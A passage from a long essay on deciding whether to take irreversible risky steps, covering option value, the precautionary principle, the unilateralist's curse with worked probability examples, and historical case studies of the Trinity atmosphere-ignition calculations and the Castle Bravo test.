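The value of waiting also depends on what rivals know about each other. In the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a reason to skimp on safety in order to finish first, and the danger can grow as the teams learn more about each other. But *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that when firms have agreed to go slowly, a long lag before anyone can see a firm's progress makes cheating more attractive. These results are compatible because knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while being able to catch a rival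 cheating makes it safer to agree to wait. The example leaves out the possibility that a group could tell its rival about a flaw it finds during the wait, which would make waiting more valuable.

### The case against delay

Delay can do harm even when there is no rival. If people are dying of a disease that the project would cure, some of them will die during the check. In the example without a rival, acting now is better than waiting if the delay does more than about 48 units of harm. That threshold is high, nearly half of all the project could gain, but the harm from delay in an emergency could exceed it.

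The main problem with strong versions of the precautionary principle, which demand that whoever creates a possible risk prove that their action is safe, is that inaction creates risks too. A rule against any course not proven safe therefore forbids stopping as well as going ahead. Sunstein (2003) makes this objection in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, writing that such a rule "leads in no direction at all". The criticism seems decisive against the strong version, but it has much less force against a group that has estimated the dangers of stopping and of going ahead and found one to be far larger.

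Sunstein still thinks irreversibility matters. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes a narrower rule, under which regulators who don't know how large or how likely an irreversible harm is should pay for an option to prevent it later. It also proposes a separate principle of special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. The narrower rule is more useful than the strong one because it lets regulators reject an option that costs too much.

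Sometimes both choices are irreversible. A country cannot recover the money it spends on cutting emissions if warming turns out to be mild, but if it waits and warming turns out to be severe, it cannot undo the warming. Sunstein (2008) suggests in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "act, then learn" may be better for the climate than the "wait and learn" approach favoured by people who want research first, because early precautions keep more choices open. Waiting is therefore not always the cautious choice, and the group has to ask which option would leave it, and everyone else, more able to change course. Sunstein points out that even a five-year delay in drilling for Alaskan oil is an irreversible loss, since nobody gets the oil when they would have had it. But the oil can still be drilled later, whereas an extinct species cannot be recovered.

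Extinction is also difficult because the loss may not be measurable on the same scale as the gain. Sunstein distinguishes losing an option from losing something unlike any possible replacement. The worked example treats disaster as a larger amount of the same thing as the gain, which is fine for money but doubtful for a species or a city. Anyone who rejects a single scale will not accept −10,000 as a description of the loss, but could still agree that a check that halves the chance of disaster is worth having.

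Some delays produce no new information. A group may spend a year asking colleagues who trained in the same laboratory to repeat a calculation with the same data, and if the mistake is in the data, the year is wasted. According to the OECD chapter, delay has no benefit when it cannot reduce ignorance. Before waiting, a group should be able to say what it expects to learn and which finding would make it stop the project, since waiting serves no purpose if no finding would change its decision.

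When waiting will teach us nothing more, the choice is between acting now and never acting. In the example, never acting is better, though only by 1, so it is a mistake to conclude from this alone, as people sometimes do, that we may as well go ahead.

### Splitting the project into stages

The group faces less of a conflict between acting and waiting if it can divide the project so that the early steps are reversible and produce evidence about the later ones. It then gets some of the benefits of acting and keeps the option to pull out. Drug companies do this by running trials in rounds, which gives them a chance to stop before each new round.

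Suppose the project in the example has a reversible first stage that brings in a fifth of the gain immediately and exposes 80% of flaws before they do any harm. The rest of the project follows after the usual delay. This plan is worth about 76, compared with 47 for waiting for the check. Nearly all of the improvement comes from exposing more flaws than the check, which exposes half. If the first stage also exposed only half, the plan would be worth less than 48.

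A stage is worth much more if it tests what people are worried about, which the one-megaton shot before Cannikin could not do. The group must also be able to stop in practice after each stage, and that gets harder as it commits more to the project. American courts have recognised a version of this problem. Sunstein notes that they insist on environmental statements early enough for agencies to consider them before making irretrievable commitments.

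Some projects can't be usefully divided into a reversible stage and an irreversible one. A small field trial of a plant whose seeds blow away on the wind is already a release, so the supposedly reversible first stage contains the irreversible step. In other projects, the danger appears only at full scale. If a group would get no real evidence about a disaster until it happened, the group shouldn't call the project staged just because the work comes in several parts.

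## When several groups could each act alone

Several groups can often take the same irreversible step. If each decides for itself, the step goes ahead as soon as one of them judges it safe, so the most optimistic group decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. Groups that can each act alone will take harmful steps too often, even if all of them mean well.

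"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Even if many other landowners had considered importing rabbits and decided against it, Austin's decision alone would have been enough to introduce them.

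### Why good motives don't remove it

In the model, each actor estimates the value of a step to the world and acts if the estimate is positive. The estimates are as likely to be too low as too high, but a harmful step will be taken if even one actor overestimates its value enough to think it beneficial. The average of many estimates tends to be close to the true value, but the highest tends to be above it, and the gap grows with the number of actors. The same problem occurs at auctions, where it is known as the winner's curse because the winning bidder has probably overvalued the item.

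Let V be the true value of the step (negative if it is harmful), N the number of actors, and F(x) the chance that an actor's error is below x. Then:

P(someone acts) = 1 − F(−V)^N

A harmful step is avoided only if all N actors hold back, and each holds back only if its error is too small to make the step look good. Suppose that errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the true value of the step is −1. A single actor would take the step about 16% of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one takes it is about even. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), includes a proof that this chance rises towards certainty as actors join, unless errors are limited in size and even the largest possible error could not make the step look good.

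Rivals in a race may also act too early, but they want a prize, and the unilateralist's curse arises without one.

### Five groups

Suppose five groups could each take a harmful step, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one takes the step. That chance rises to 65% with ten groups and 88% with twenty.

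If at least three of the five must agree, the chance is far lower:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five groups make the mistake.

In practice, rival groups are likely to share some of their errors. Stickler, Ott and colleagues (2023) model this in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* by making each new piece of evidence either common to everyone or private to each observer. In a cruder version for the five groups, half the time they all rely on the same evidence and reach the same verdict, and otherwise they judge independently. The table also shows how often each rule would block a good step if each group has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting one.

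| Who decides | Harmful step taken, independent errors | Good step missed, independent errors | Harmful step taken, verdict shared half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one group | 41% | 0.001% | 25% |
| One group chosen in advance | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Four of the five | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

Shared errors make the curse milder, since five groups that think alike are in effect one group. But they also remove much of the protection that a vote would give. When the groups share half their verdicts, a harmful step gets through 5% of the time even under a unanimity rule, because all five sometimes make the same mistake.

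Stickler and colleagues also found a reason for whichever group is ready first to doubt its conclusion. In their model, observers who never talk to each other gather evidence until they are sure enough to decide. When they all see some of the same evidence, the first to decide is just as confident as an observer working alone, but less accurate. The others are still undecided, probably because their private evidence points the other way. Taking a majority among the first fifth to decide helps only a little. The result could reverse if the early deciders have better evidence, but a group can't infer from finishing first that its evidence is better.

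### Three ways to conform

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity". Under this principle, an actor who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to follow it.

The actors can deliberate together, sharing their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This works very well in the model, where they can average their estimates. In reality, they may still disagree after hearing everything, or may not know that the others exist. Sharing can also be dangerous in itself, as it would be for scientists who had accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV.

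An actor can also require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting. Its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, and in that case the others probably think the step is bad. It should therefore judge the step as if its own estimate were the highest. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should require 0.54, and each of four should require 1, which is one standard deviation of the error in an estimate.

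*Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* points out that if every group reasons like this and stays silent, their silence no longer shows what they think, so each has a reason to trust its own judgment again. The solution is for each group that favours the step to act only some of the time. If harmful and good steps are equally common and matter equally, each of the five groups should act on a favourable verdict about half the time. The chance that a harmful step is taken then falls from 41% to 23%, but the groups miss 5% of good steps. A three-of-five vote does much better on both measures. It would also be odd to decide on an irreversible step at random, and a group can get much the same effect by requiring stronger evidence.

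People don't seem to adjust enough by themselves. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers, and found that people generally act alone too often. In one game, a group opened box A unless any member insisted on box B, and each member had a private hint of known reliability. Baldava's *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game, gives approximate figures for how reliable a hint had to be before people insisted on box B. When they played for a cent, this threshold was about 76% in a group of three and about 77% in a group of fifty. The best threshold rises from about 75% to 97%, so people were roughly right in the small group but far too bold in the large one.

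Lewis and colleagues also found that people avoid being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which restrains them when few can act and they know the stakes are high. This is mildly reassuring when only a handful of laboratories could act, but less so if they work in secret, because they may expect to escape blame.

The last way to conform is to defer to the group, which Bostrom and colleagues call "comply in action, defy in thought". An actor can keep its opinion but let a law, an institution or a majority vote decide what happens. Even a silly rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards action, as the second row of the table shows. A more sensible example is from 1974, when American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different sources) until participants at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the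 next year.

A simple majority may not be enough when the harm is much larger than the benefit. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2012) proposed requiring a supermajority of states for solar geoengineering, which is cheap enough for one country to do alone. The rule gives the best outcome in his model, though Weitzman (2015) admits this result depends on "very strong assumptions".

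### What a group can do in secret

A group that can't consult anyone can't deliberate or vote with the other groups, but it can still obey a law or moratorium if one exists. National laws are of limited use when the danger is international, because a project banned in other countries can still go ahead in the most permissive one.

A group can also adjust its own judgment, but to do so it needs to know roughly how many others could act and how much their evidence overlaps with its own. A secretive group will probably underestimate how many others could act, since its rivals are likely to be hiding too.

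The remaining option is to imagine a vote and act only if a majority would approve. It is unclear how people who don't know the secret could vote on it, so Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining that they did know it and asking what they would want done in the real world, where it is still secret. A poll of only the groups able to take the step is skewed towards going ahead, because anyone who thought the step a terrible idea may never have built the means to take it. It makes sense to include those people, and there is a moral case for including everyone the step would affect.

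An imagined vote depends on the group's guesses about what other people think, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. A group that concludes most competent outsiders would approve has therefore learned very little, because its guess mostly reflects its own view. But if it concludes that most would object even after seeing its evidence, it has a strong reason to stop.

### The critics

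Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that societies already manage the problem in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch such dangers. Entrepreneurs should try ideas that most people consider worthless, since a failed business does limited damage. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for unlikely disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, with future AI as an example of all three. His reassurance depends on somebody later in the process who can catch the mistake, and an unreviewed group about to do something irreversible has no such person.

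*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a more hostile essay, cites people who did a great deal of good by defying those around them. They include Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. The essay also argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a principle of conformity would add to it.

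Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that following their principle throughout history would have done more good than harm. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. They offer two explanations for why ignoring the principle may have worked out well. Humanity may have been lucky, in which case actors should adopt the principle now. Or the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority, in which case removing it could make things worse wherever that deference survives.

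The second explanation seems more plausible for science in Galileo's time, but it gives little support to a secret project today. Pressure to conform comes largely from outsiders who know what a group is planning, and the pressure inside the group may well be to go ahead.

The heroic cases also differ from the model. Slaveholders did not share Tubman's aims, whereas the model is about people who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Doctors could have stopped washing their hands if Semmelweis had been wrong. Petrov refused to help set off something irreversible. Bostrom and colleagues count blocking as a version of the curse, since a single veto can stop a good project, and the last row of the table shows how often that could happen. But wrongly blocking a project is less serious than wrongly going ahead if the blocked project can proceed later, which is the point of option value.

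### Warning people and taking the step

Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War is the hardest case for the principle, because most of the officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against it. But the public and Congress still had to decide what to do with the information he leaked, whereas Austin left nobody else anything to decide when he released his rabbits.

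This suggests that warning people about a danger should require much less justification than taking a physical step that nobody can undo. A mistaken warning can do harm, but other people can examine it and reject it. A warning may also prompt the independent review that the group lacked.

Publishing a dangerous method is closer to the physical step, because nobody can withdraw it. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive* magazine worked out and printed the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which only four governments were thought to possess. The same problem arises in disputes over publishing virus experiments. Even a private warning can have large effects. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion, and at first decided to tell no one. When war broke out he told colleagues, and this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded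 he had overestimated the German threat. So a group should try to warn people that a danger exists without explaining how to produce it.

### Being the only group that thinks a step is safe

Suppose again that good and harmful steps are equally common and that each group judges correctly 90% of the time. A group that judges a step to be good should put the odds at 9 to 1 that it is right. If it then learns that one other group disagrees, the odds drop to even. If all four other groups disagree, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is wrong.

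More often, a group knows only that the others haven't acted. It should still count this as evidence against the step, even if the others have said nothing. If each of the four had only a 50% chance of having considered the step, their inaction lowers the odds from 9 to 1 in favour to about even.

Overlapping evidence makes agreement much less informative. If the groups share half their verdicts, as in the last column of the table, approval by all five raises the odds only from 9 to 1 to about 15 to 1. Disagreement can be overcounted too. If the four opponents all rely on one doubtful assumption, they count as one, and the odds are about even again.

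The lone group may also be right because it knows something the others don't, such as the result of a new measurement. This is the best reason it could have for disagreeing, but it should be able to say what it knows and why that would change a competent opponent's mind. If it can safely share the information with even one of the other groups, it should do so before acting.

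## The calculations on igniting the atmosphere, 1942 to 1946

The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, had no other group they could consult. Before they tested a bomb at the Trinity site in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, they had to satisfy themselves that it would not set fire to the air. An atomic bomb might supply the enormous heat needed for fusion, in which light atomic nuclei join and release energy. If nitrogen nuclei near the bomb fused and heated the surrounding air enough to make more of them fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

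The physicists checked for themselves whether the atmosphere would ignite and correctly concluded that it would not. It is harder to judge how good their check was, because most of the story comes from accounts given ten to fifty years later, and the earliest publicly available full calculation dates from a year after the test.

### Who raised the fear and who heard about it

At a 1942 meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb could ignite the nitrogen in the air. He was interested in using that heat to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, described the meeting in a 1991 interview, which the journalist Horgan transcribed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Bethe was recalling events from almost fifty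 years earlier, but later histories agree that the idea was Teller's.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct Los Alamos, took the news to his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lakeside holiday house in Michigan. Compton's account, in a 1956 memoir, is also a later recollection, and the date of the trip is uncertain. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) puts it in the summer of 1942, and the magazine *Nautilus* in July 1943. The earlier date fits Bethe's account better. Compton was a good person to ask because he was a leading expert on how radiation carries energy out of very hot air. As he remembered it, the two men decided that further experiments were needed to confirm that the atmosphere was safe.

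Meanwhile Bethe made the first check and, as he recalled, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". He said that Teller and Oppenheimer were soon convinced. In an earlier interview, from 1982, he said that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that Teller's figures rested on some unjustified assumptions, according to Nautilus. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski, for more detailed study. Compton, the most senior scientist in this account, had heard about the possible danger, but Bethe believed that he never saw either set of calculations.

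The laboratory's official history, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), is the nearest thing to a document of the time. David Hawkins wrote the relevant part in 1946 and 1947, after the test but long before the memoirs. He wrote that the question received "the most careful attention" early in the project. In the calculation he described, the air would lose energy 60 times faster than it gained it, even at a temperature more than a hundred times higher than an atomic bomb would produce.

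Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written a report on the subject in 1943, but it is known only from a reference in the archives. So the group probably had at least one written calculation two years before the test, though outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

None of these accounts describes a meeting at which anyone weighed the remaining risk and formally accepted it. Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about nuclear planning in *The Doomsday Machine*, found no evidence that the scientists ever told the country's civilian leaders about the risk. The project appears to have simply continued once the calculations had persuaded the physicists.

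By the time of the test, the fear had become a joke. Bethe remembered Enrico Fermi, the leading experimental physicist there, taking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, wrote in an eyewitness account that the flash lasted so long that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire.

Accounts conflict on what Fermi believed. According to Bethe, Fermi never thought ignition was possible, but according to Ellsberg, Fermi did not accept Bethe's assurance that it was impossible. CounterPunch's *Trinity Bomb Test* (2025), an opinion piece, quotes Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which says that Fermi thought ignition unlikely but "worried whether there were undiscovered phenomena" that might appear in such extreme heat. All three accounts could be roughly true, since Fermi could have dismissed the danger Teller described,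 worried about dangers nobody had described, and joked about both.

The Germans may have had a similar scare. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear reaction might continue without end. Heisenberg gave no final answer, and Hitler was "plainly not delighted". Germany gave up on a bomb because its scientists doubted that they could build one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

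### How LA-602 argues that air will not burn

People usually cite the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. The report is dated 14 August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity and about three weeks after the United States exploded an atomic bomb under water at Bikini Atoll. The government kept it secret until 1973, according to Nautilus, or 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

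A bonfire keeps burning only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, and LA-602 applies the same test to air. Energy comes in when two nitrogen nuclei fuse. It goes out mainly through electrons, which give off X-rays as they move through the hot gas. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes and the hot region cools. The report calls the ratio between the two a "safety factor":

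Safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

Fusion can sustain itself only if this number falls below 1. The report also accounts for the nuclei being hotter than the electrons, as they would be because nuclei pass energy to each other more easily than to particles thousands of times lighter. Cooler electrons radiate less energy, so this correction makes ignition look more likely.

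Nobody had measured how often two nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever they were unsure. In other words, they calculated a conservative bound, using these assumptions:

| What was unknown | What the report assumed |
|---|---|
| How often nitrogen nuclei fuse | They react whenever they come close enough to touch, however slowly they are moving |
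| Which reaction follows | Always the most energetic of the likely ones, which releases 17.7 million electron volts |
| Where the energy goes | All of it heats the gas on the spot, and none of it disperses |

They then repeated the calculation with a more realistic rate of fusion, which allowed for the electrical repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature in both versions.

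They also looked for other reactions that might be worse. An explosion over the ocean could raise clouds of steam, and the hydrogen in the steam might react with nitrogen. The particles thrown out by one reaction might also set off others. They dismissed both possibilities, partly because the measured values for reactions between nitrogen and neutrons were far below the value they had assumed for reactions between two nitrogen nuclei.

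The three physicists still found it a "disquieting feature" that the safety factor shrinks as the temperature rises, in a passage Wiescher quotes in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*. Just above 10 million electron volts, or more than a hundred billion degrees, the factor drops to only about 1.6.

The margin of 1.6 is conservative because LA-602 set the reaction rate, which nobody had measured, at the highest value its theory allowed. The bombs of the time also could not produce the temperature in question. Bethe (1946) estimated in a public article that the air around an atomic bomb would reach about a million degrees, and LA-602 concludes that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to the dangerous temperature. Even then, the X-rays would collide with electrons on their way out of such a large volume and carry off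 still more energy.

This argument is fairly strong because not all of its parts depend on the rate of nitrogen fusion. The amount of air that a bomb can heat depends mostly on the bomb's energy. For Trinity to ignite the atmosphere, nitrogen would have had to react enormously more readily than the report assumed in its worst case, at temperatures where the electrical repulsion between nuclei should have made fusion very rare. However, the estimates of the rate all came from the same theory of nuclei, so if that theory was wrong, even a conservative bound could have been wrong.

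The report's last page is more cautious than its abstract. The abstract calls a chain reaction in air "impossible", but the conclusion says only that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, and allows that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going. It warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument is complex and lacks "satisfactory experimental foundations".

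The official history, by Hawkins and colleagues, omits these doubts and describes the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere as "assured by science and common sense". That may be a fair summary of what most physicists at Los Alamos believed, but the physicists who wrote down the calculation were less confident.

### The rate nobody had measured

Wiescher and Langanke point out that the group could not strictly rule out ignition without a measured fusion rate. Before Trinity, the physicists had only theory to estimate how much energy fusion would add, but they had some experimental evidence about how fast a fireball would lose energy. Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that confirmed Compton's estimates of that loss.

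Teller wrote to Fermi on 31 October 1945 that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He added that the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Of the dated comments on the Trinity test by people who worked on the problem, this is the closest to it in time. But Teller badly wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, and the comparison made that bomb look safe.

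Bethe took the opposite view in March 1946. He argued that the extrapolation was short, because nuclei near a bomb move with less energy than those physicists normally study in the laboratory. Theory had always agreed with experiment in tests on light nuclei at such low energies. The main danger he saw was a resonance, a narrow range of energies in which nuclei react unusually readily. He reported that even the strongest possible resonance left the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

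Bethe also used the stars as evidence. Stars contain the same elements as air and water, and their centres are about twenty times hotter than the air around a bomb, yet their fuel lasts for millions or billions of years. He admitted that this evidence was only supplementary, because astronomers' estimates of the temperature inside stars also come from theory. For a bomb the size of Trinity, his argument seems more convincing than Teller's remark. But he wrote that a detailed check before testing any improved bomb would be "absolutely essential".

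The measurement came too late for Trinity. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for a new particle accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which began operating in 1952. Alexander Zucker and other experimenters used it to fuse nitrogen nuclei and found that they react less often than LA-602 had assumed, so the policy of exaggeration had worked as intended. Zucker later said that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why anyone wanted the data. This secrecy had one advantage, since people who don't know which result would be reassuring can't bias their work towards it.

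In 1951, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller also asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to redo the theory from first principles. According to a comment by the historian Alex Wellerstein, which Horgan (2023) reprints in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, they found better ways to set up the problem but reached essentially the same conclusion.

### Three in a million

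Many accounts of Trinity say the physicists put the chance of destroying the world at about three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck reported that Compton told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to the article, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

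In Buck's version, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was somewhere below it. But LA-602 contains no probabilities. It compares two rates of energy flow and finds that one is larger. Nautilus casts doubt on the interview because many of Compton's quotations in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. That doesn't prove that Buck invented the number, but it makes the interview a poor source for such a famous estimate.

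Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, revived the figure in a 1975 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warning that nuclear explosions might still ignite the air or the sea. By then, the figure was supposedly a probability that the physicists had calculated. Bethe replied that there had never been any such probability. In a letter quoted by Inside Science, he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

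The number has also changed in the retelling. Both of Horgan's articles give it as "one in three million", which is nine times smaller than three in a million. The "Compton constant", an estimate of the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI, takes its name from the story.

Bethe was right that the calculation did not produce a probability, because if energy losses exceed gains, the air does not burn. But this holds only if the calculation is sound, and the formula for argument error adds a second term for the chance that it isn't. Compton never saw the calculations and had to decide how far to trust Bethe and Konopinski, so it made sense for him to think in terms of odds.

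Dudley's article led to one more check. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory told the Department of Energy that "extremely conservative calculations" ruled ignition out completely. In 1979 two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published an analysis showing that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such an explosion under any circumstances. The sea, for example, would need about twenty times as much deuterium as it has to sustain one. Their paper, which appeared 34 years after the test, was the first full modern treatment that outside physicists could read in an ordinary journal.

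### How outside the inside checkers were

Bethe, Teller and Konopinski were as competent as anyone alive to judge the question, and they could see all of the evidence. They met the other two conditions of independent review much less well, because they could not publish and they all worked on the bomb. Bethe had helped to design one of its parts, and he told Horgan that his only worry at Trinity was that this part would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Teller, who had raised the concern about ignition, later signed the report that responded to it.

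The physicists had an unusual and powerful reason to be careful, because they would have died along with everyone else if they had been wrong. But fear of dying doesn't help people notice an assumption they all share.

Compton was less involved in the calculation and knew more than most about how hot air cools, so he could have been a valuable critic if somebody had sent him the work. But he was not really an outsider either, since he ran the Chicago laboratory that developed the reactors for making plutonium, one of the bomb's fuels.

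Breit's check in 1951 was somewhat more independent. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation notes his expertise in the physics of the upper atmosphere. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had also supervised early design work on the bomb in 1941 and 1942, before Oppenheimer took over. He then left for other war work. So by 1943 at least one physicist understood the subject and no longer worked on the bomb. The project could probably have asked him, or somebody like him, to look for mistakes before Trinity without telling anyone new that it existed.

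The check can still reasonably be called exemplary. One of the group raised the fear three years before the test, when there was plenty of time to deal with it, whereas at Cannikin the most critical memoranda came out in the last week. His colleagues took the fear seriously enough to do the calculations, and they assumed the worst about what they didn't know. They or their successors came back to the question in 1946, 1951 and the 1970s, although nobody outside could have forced them to until Dudley's article.

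It would also be unfair to blame them for not measuring the nitrogen rate, because this seems to have required a kind of accelerator that Oak Ridge had to build specially. And they had good reason not to wait for it. Hawkins and colleagues write that once enough bomb material existed, the laboratory had to count every month's delay "as a loss to the war".

The opposing case is that the group got the right answer under a weak standard. They went ahead without the key measurement, any recorded outside reader, or (unless Buck's story is true) a stated level of risk that would have made them stop. A year later, three of them still thought the subject needed more work. The argument against delay had also weakened by July 1945. Germany had surrendered in May, so Compton's choice between Nazi slavery and the end of the world no longer applied. The war with Japan was a serious reason to hurry, but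 nobody feared a Japanese atomic bomb as they had feared a German one.

Secrecy seems to have kept useful critics away. Within months of the bomb becoming public, scientists wrote to Bethe with questions. In early 1946 Percy Bridgman, who won the Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to him about the coming underwater test. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He also feared that the public might turn against science if it learned that the safety argument was flimsy. Los Alamos forwarded his views to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head. His views may have prompted LA-602, but nobody has shown this.

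An outsider might also have asked different questions. In Advanced Science News' *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, Wiescher says the physicists overlooked a slower effect, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen in the air into long-lived radioactive carbon. This effect was far less harmful than igniting the atmosphere would have been, but it did happen, and a check for ignition alone was unlikely to reveal it.

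Bethe recalled that in 1942 the group thought an atomic bomb might ignite deuterium very easily, and that they later learned this was very difficult. People on both sides could cite this mistake. It is reassuring because it made fusion look easier than it was, and so would have made the air seem more dangerous. But it also shows that some of the best physicists in the world could be badly wrong about ignition in a much simpler substance than air.

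On balance, the decision to go ahead looks reasonable, mainly because the temperatures Trinity could produce were so far below those where the margin became thin. The procedure is a worse model to follow, because the same group working the same way might have gone ahead just as confidently if the margin had been ten times smaller at the temperatures that mattered. Sending the calculation to Compton would have taken almost no effort, and a hostile review by someone like Breit would have taken one physicist a few weeks.

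### One outcome, told by survivors

The fact that the atmosphere didn't ignite is very weak evidence that the check was sound. Unlike a disaster at Cannikin, ignition of the atmosphere at Trinity would have left nobody to investigate it. Anyone able to study the test afterwards would therefore find that it had been safe, even if the odds had been terrible. Better evidence comes from what physicists learned later, especially the Oak Ridge measurements and the difficulty of starting fusion on purpose.

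The people who told the story also had reasons to tell it in a certain way. By the time Horgan interviewed him, Bethe had spent decades correcting what he considered nonsense. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject and played down the concerns that remained in 1945. Wellerstein doesn't fully accept Ellsberg's more alarming account either, but thinks it shows that the idea was harder to dismiss at the time than Bethe later made it sound. Anyone at Los Alamos who kept their doubts private probably left no record of them.

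If the 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller ever becomes public, it could answer more questions than another memoir would. It would show how much of the LA-602 argument the group had written down two years before the test, what values they used for the nitrogen rate, and whether they had already noticed that the margin shrank.

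## Calculations that were later tested or corrected: Castle Bravo and the particle colliders

Los Alamos was right that the first atomic bomb would not ignite the air. Less than nine years later, it was badly wrong about the bomb tested in Castle Bravo, but people survived that mistake and could see it.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. The bomb yielded 15 megatons. Ord and colleagues report a predicted yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and *It's The 70th Anniversary Of The Castle Bravo Nuclear Test* (Pierce, 2024) quotes the planners' own estimate as 6 megatons.

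Winds then spread the fallout over a much larger area than the planners expected, according to an official history published by the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. It reached inhabited atolls within hours and exposed about 665 islanders to too much radiation. *Castle BRAVO at 70*, published by the National Security Archive, recounts that one of the atolls, Rongelap, became uninhabitable. The National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might account for 55% of the cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae. The fallout also hit a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. Its 23 crewmen developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

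Ord and colleagues class this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the theory of the reactions involved, but they left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They made this error even though they worked in a hard science, knew the stakes were high, and had their own side within reach of the fallout. Some members of the task force that ran the test received radiation doses well above the limit set for them.

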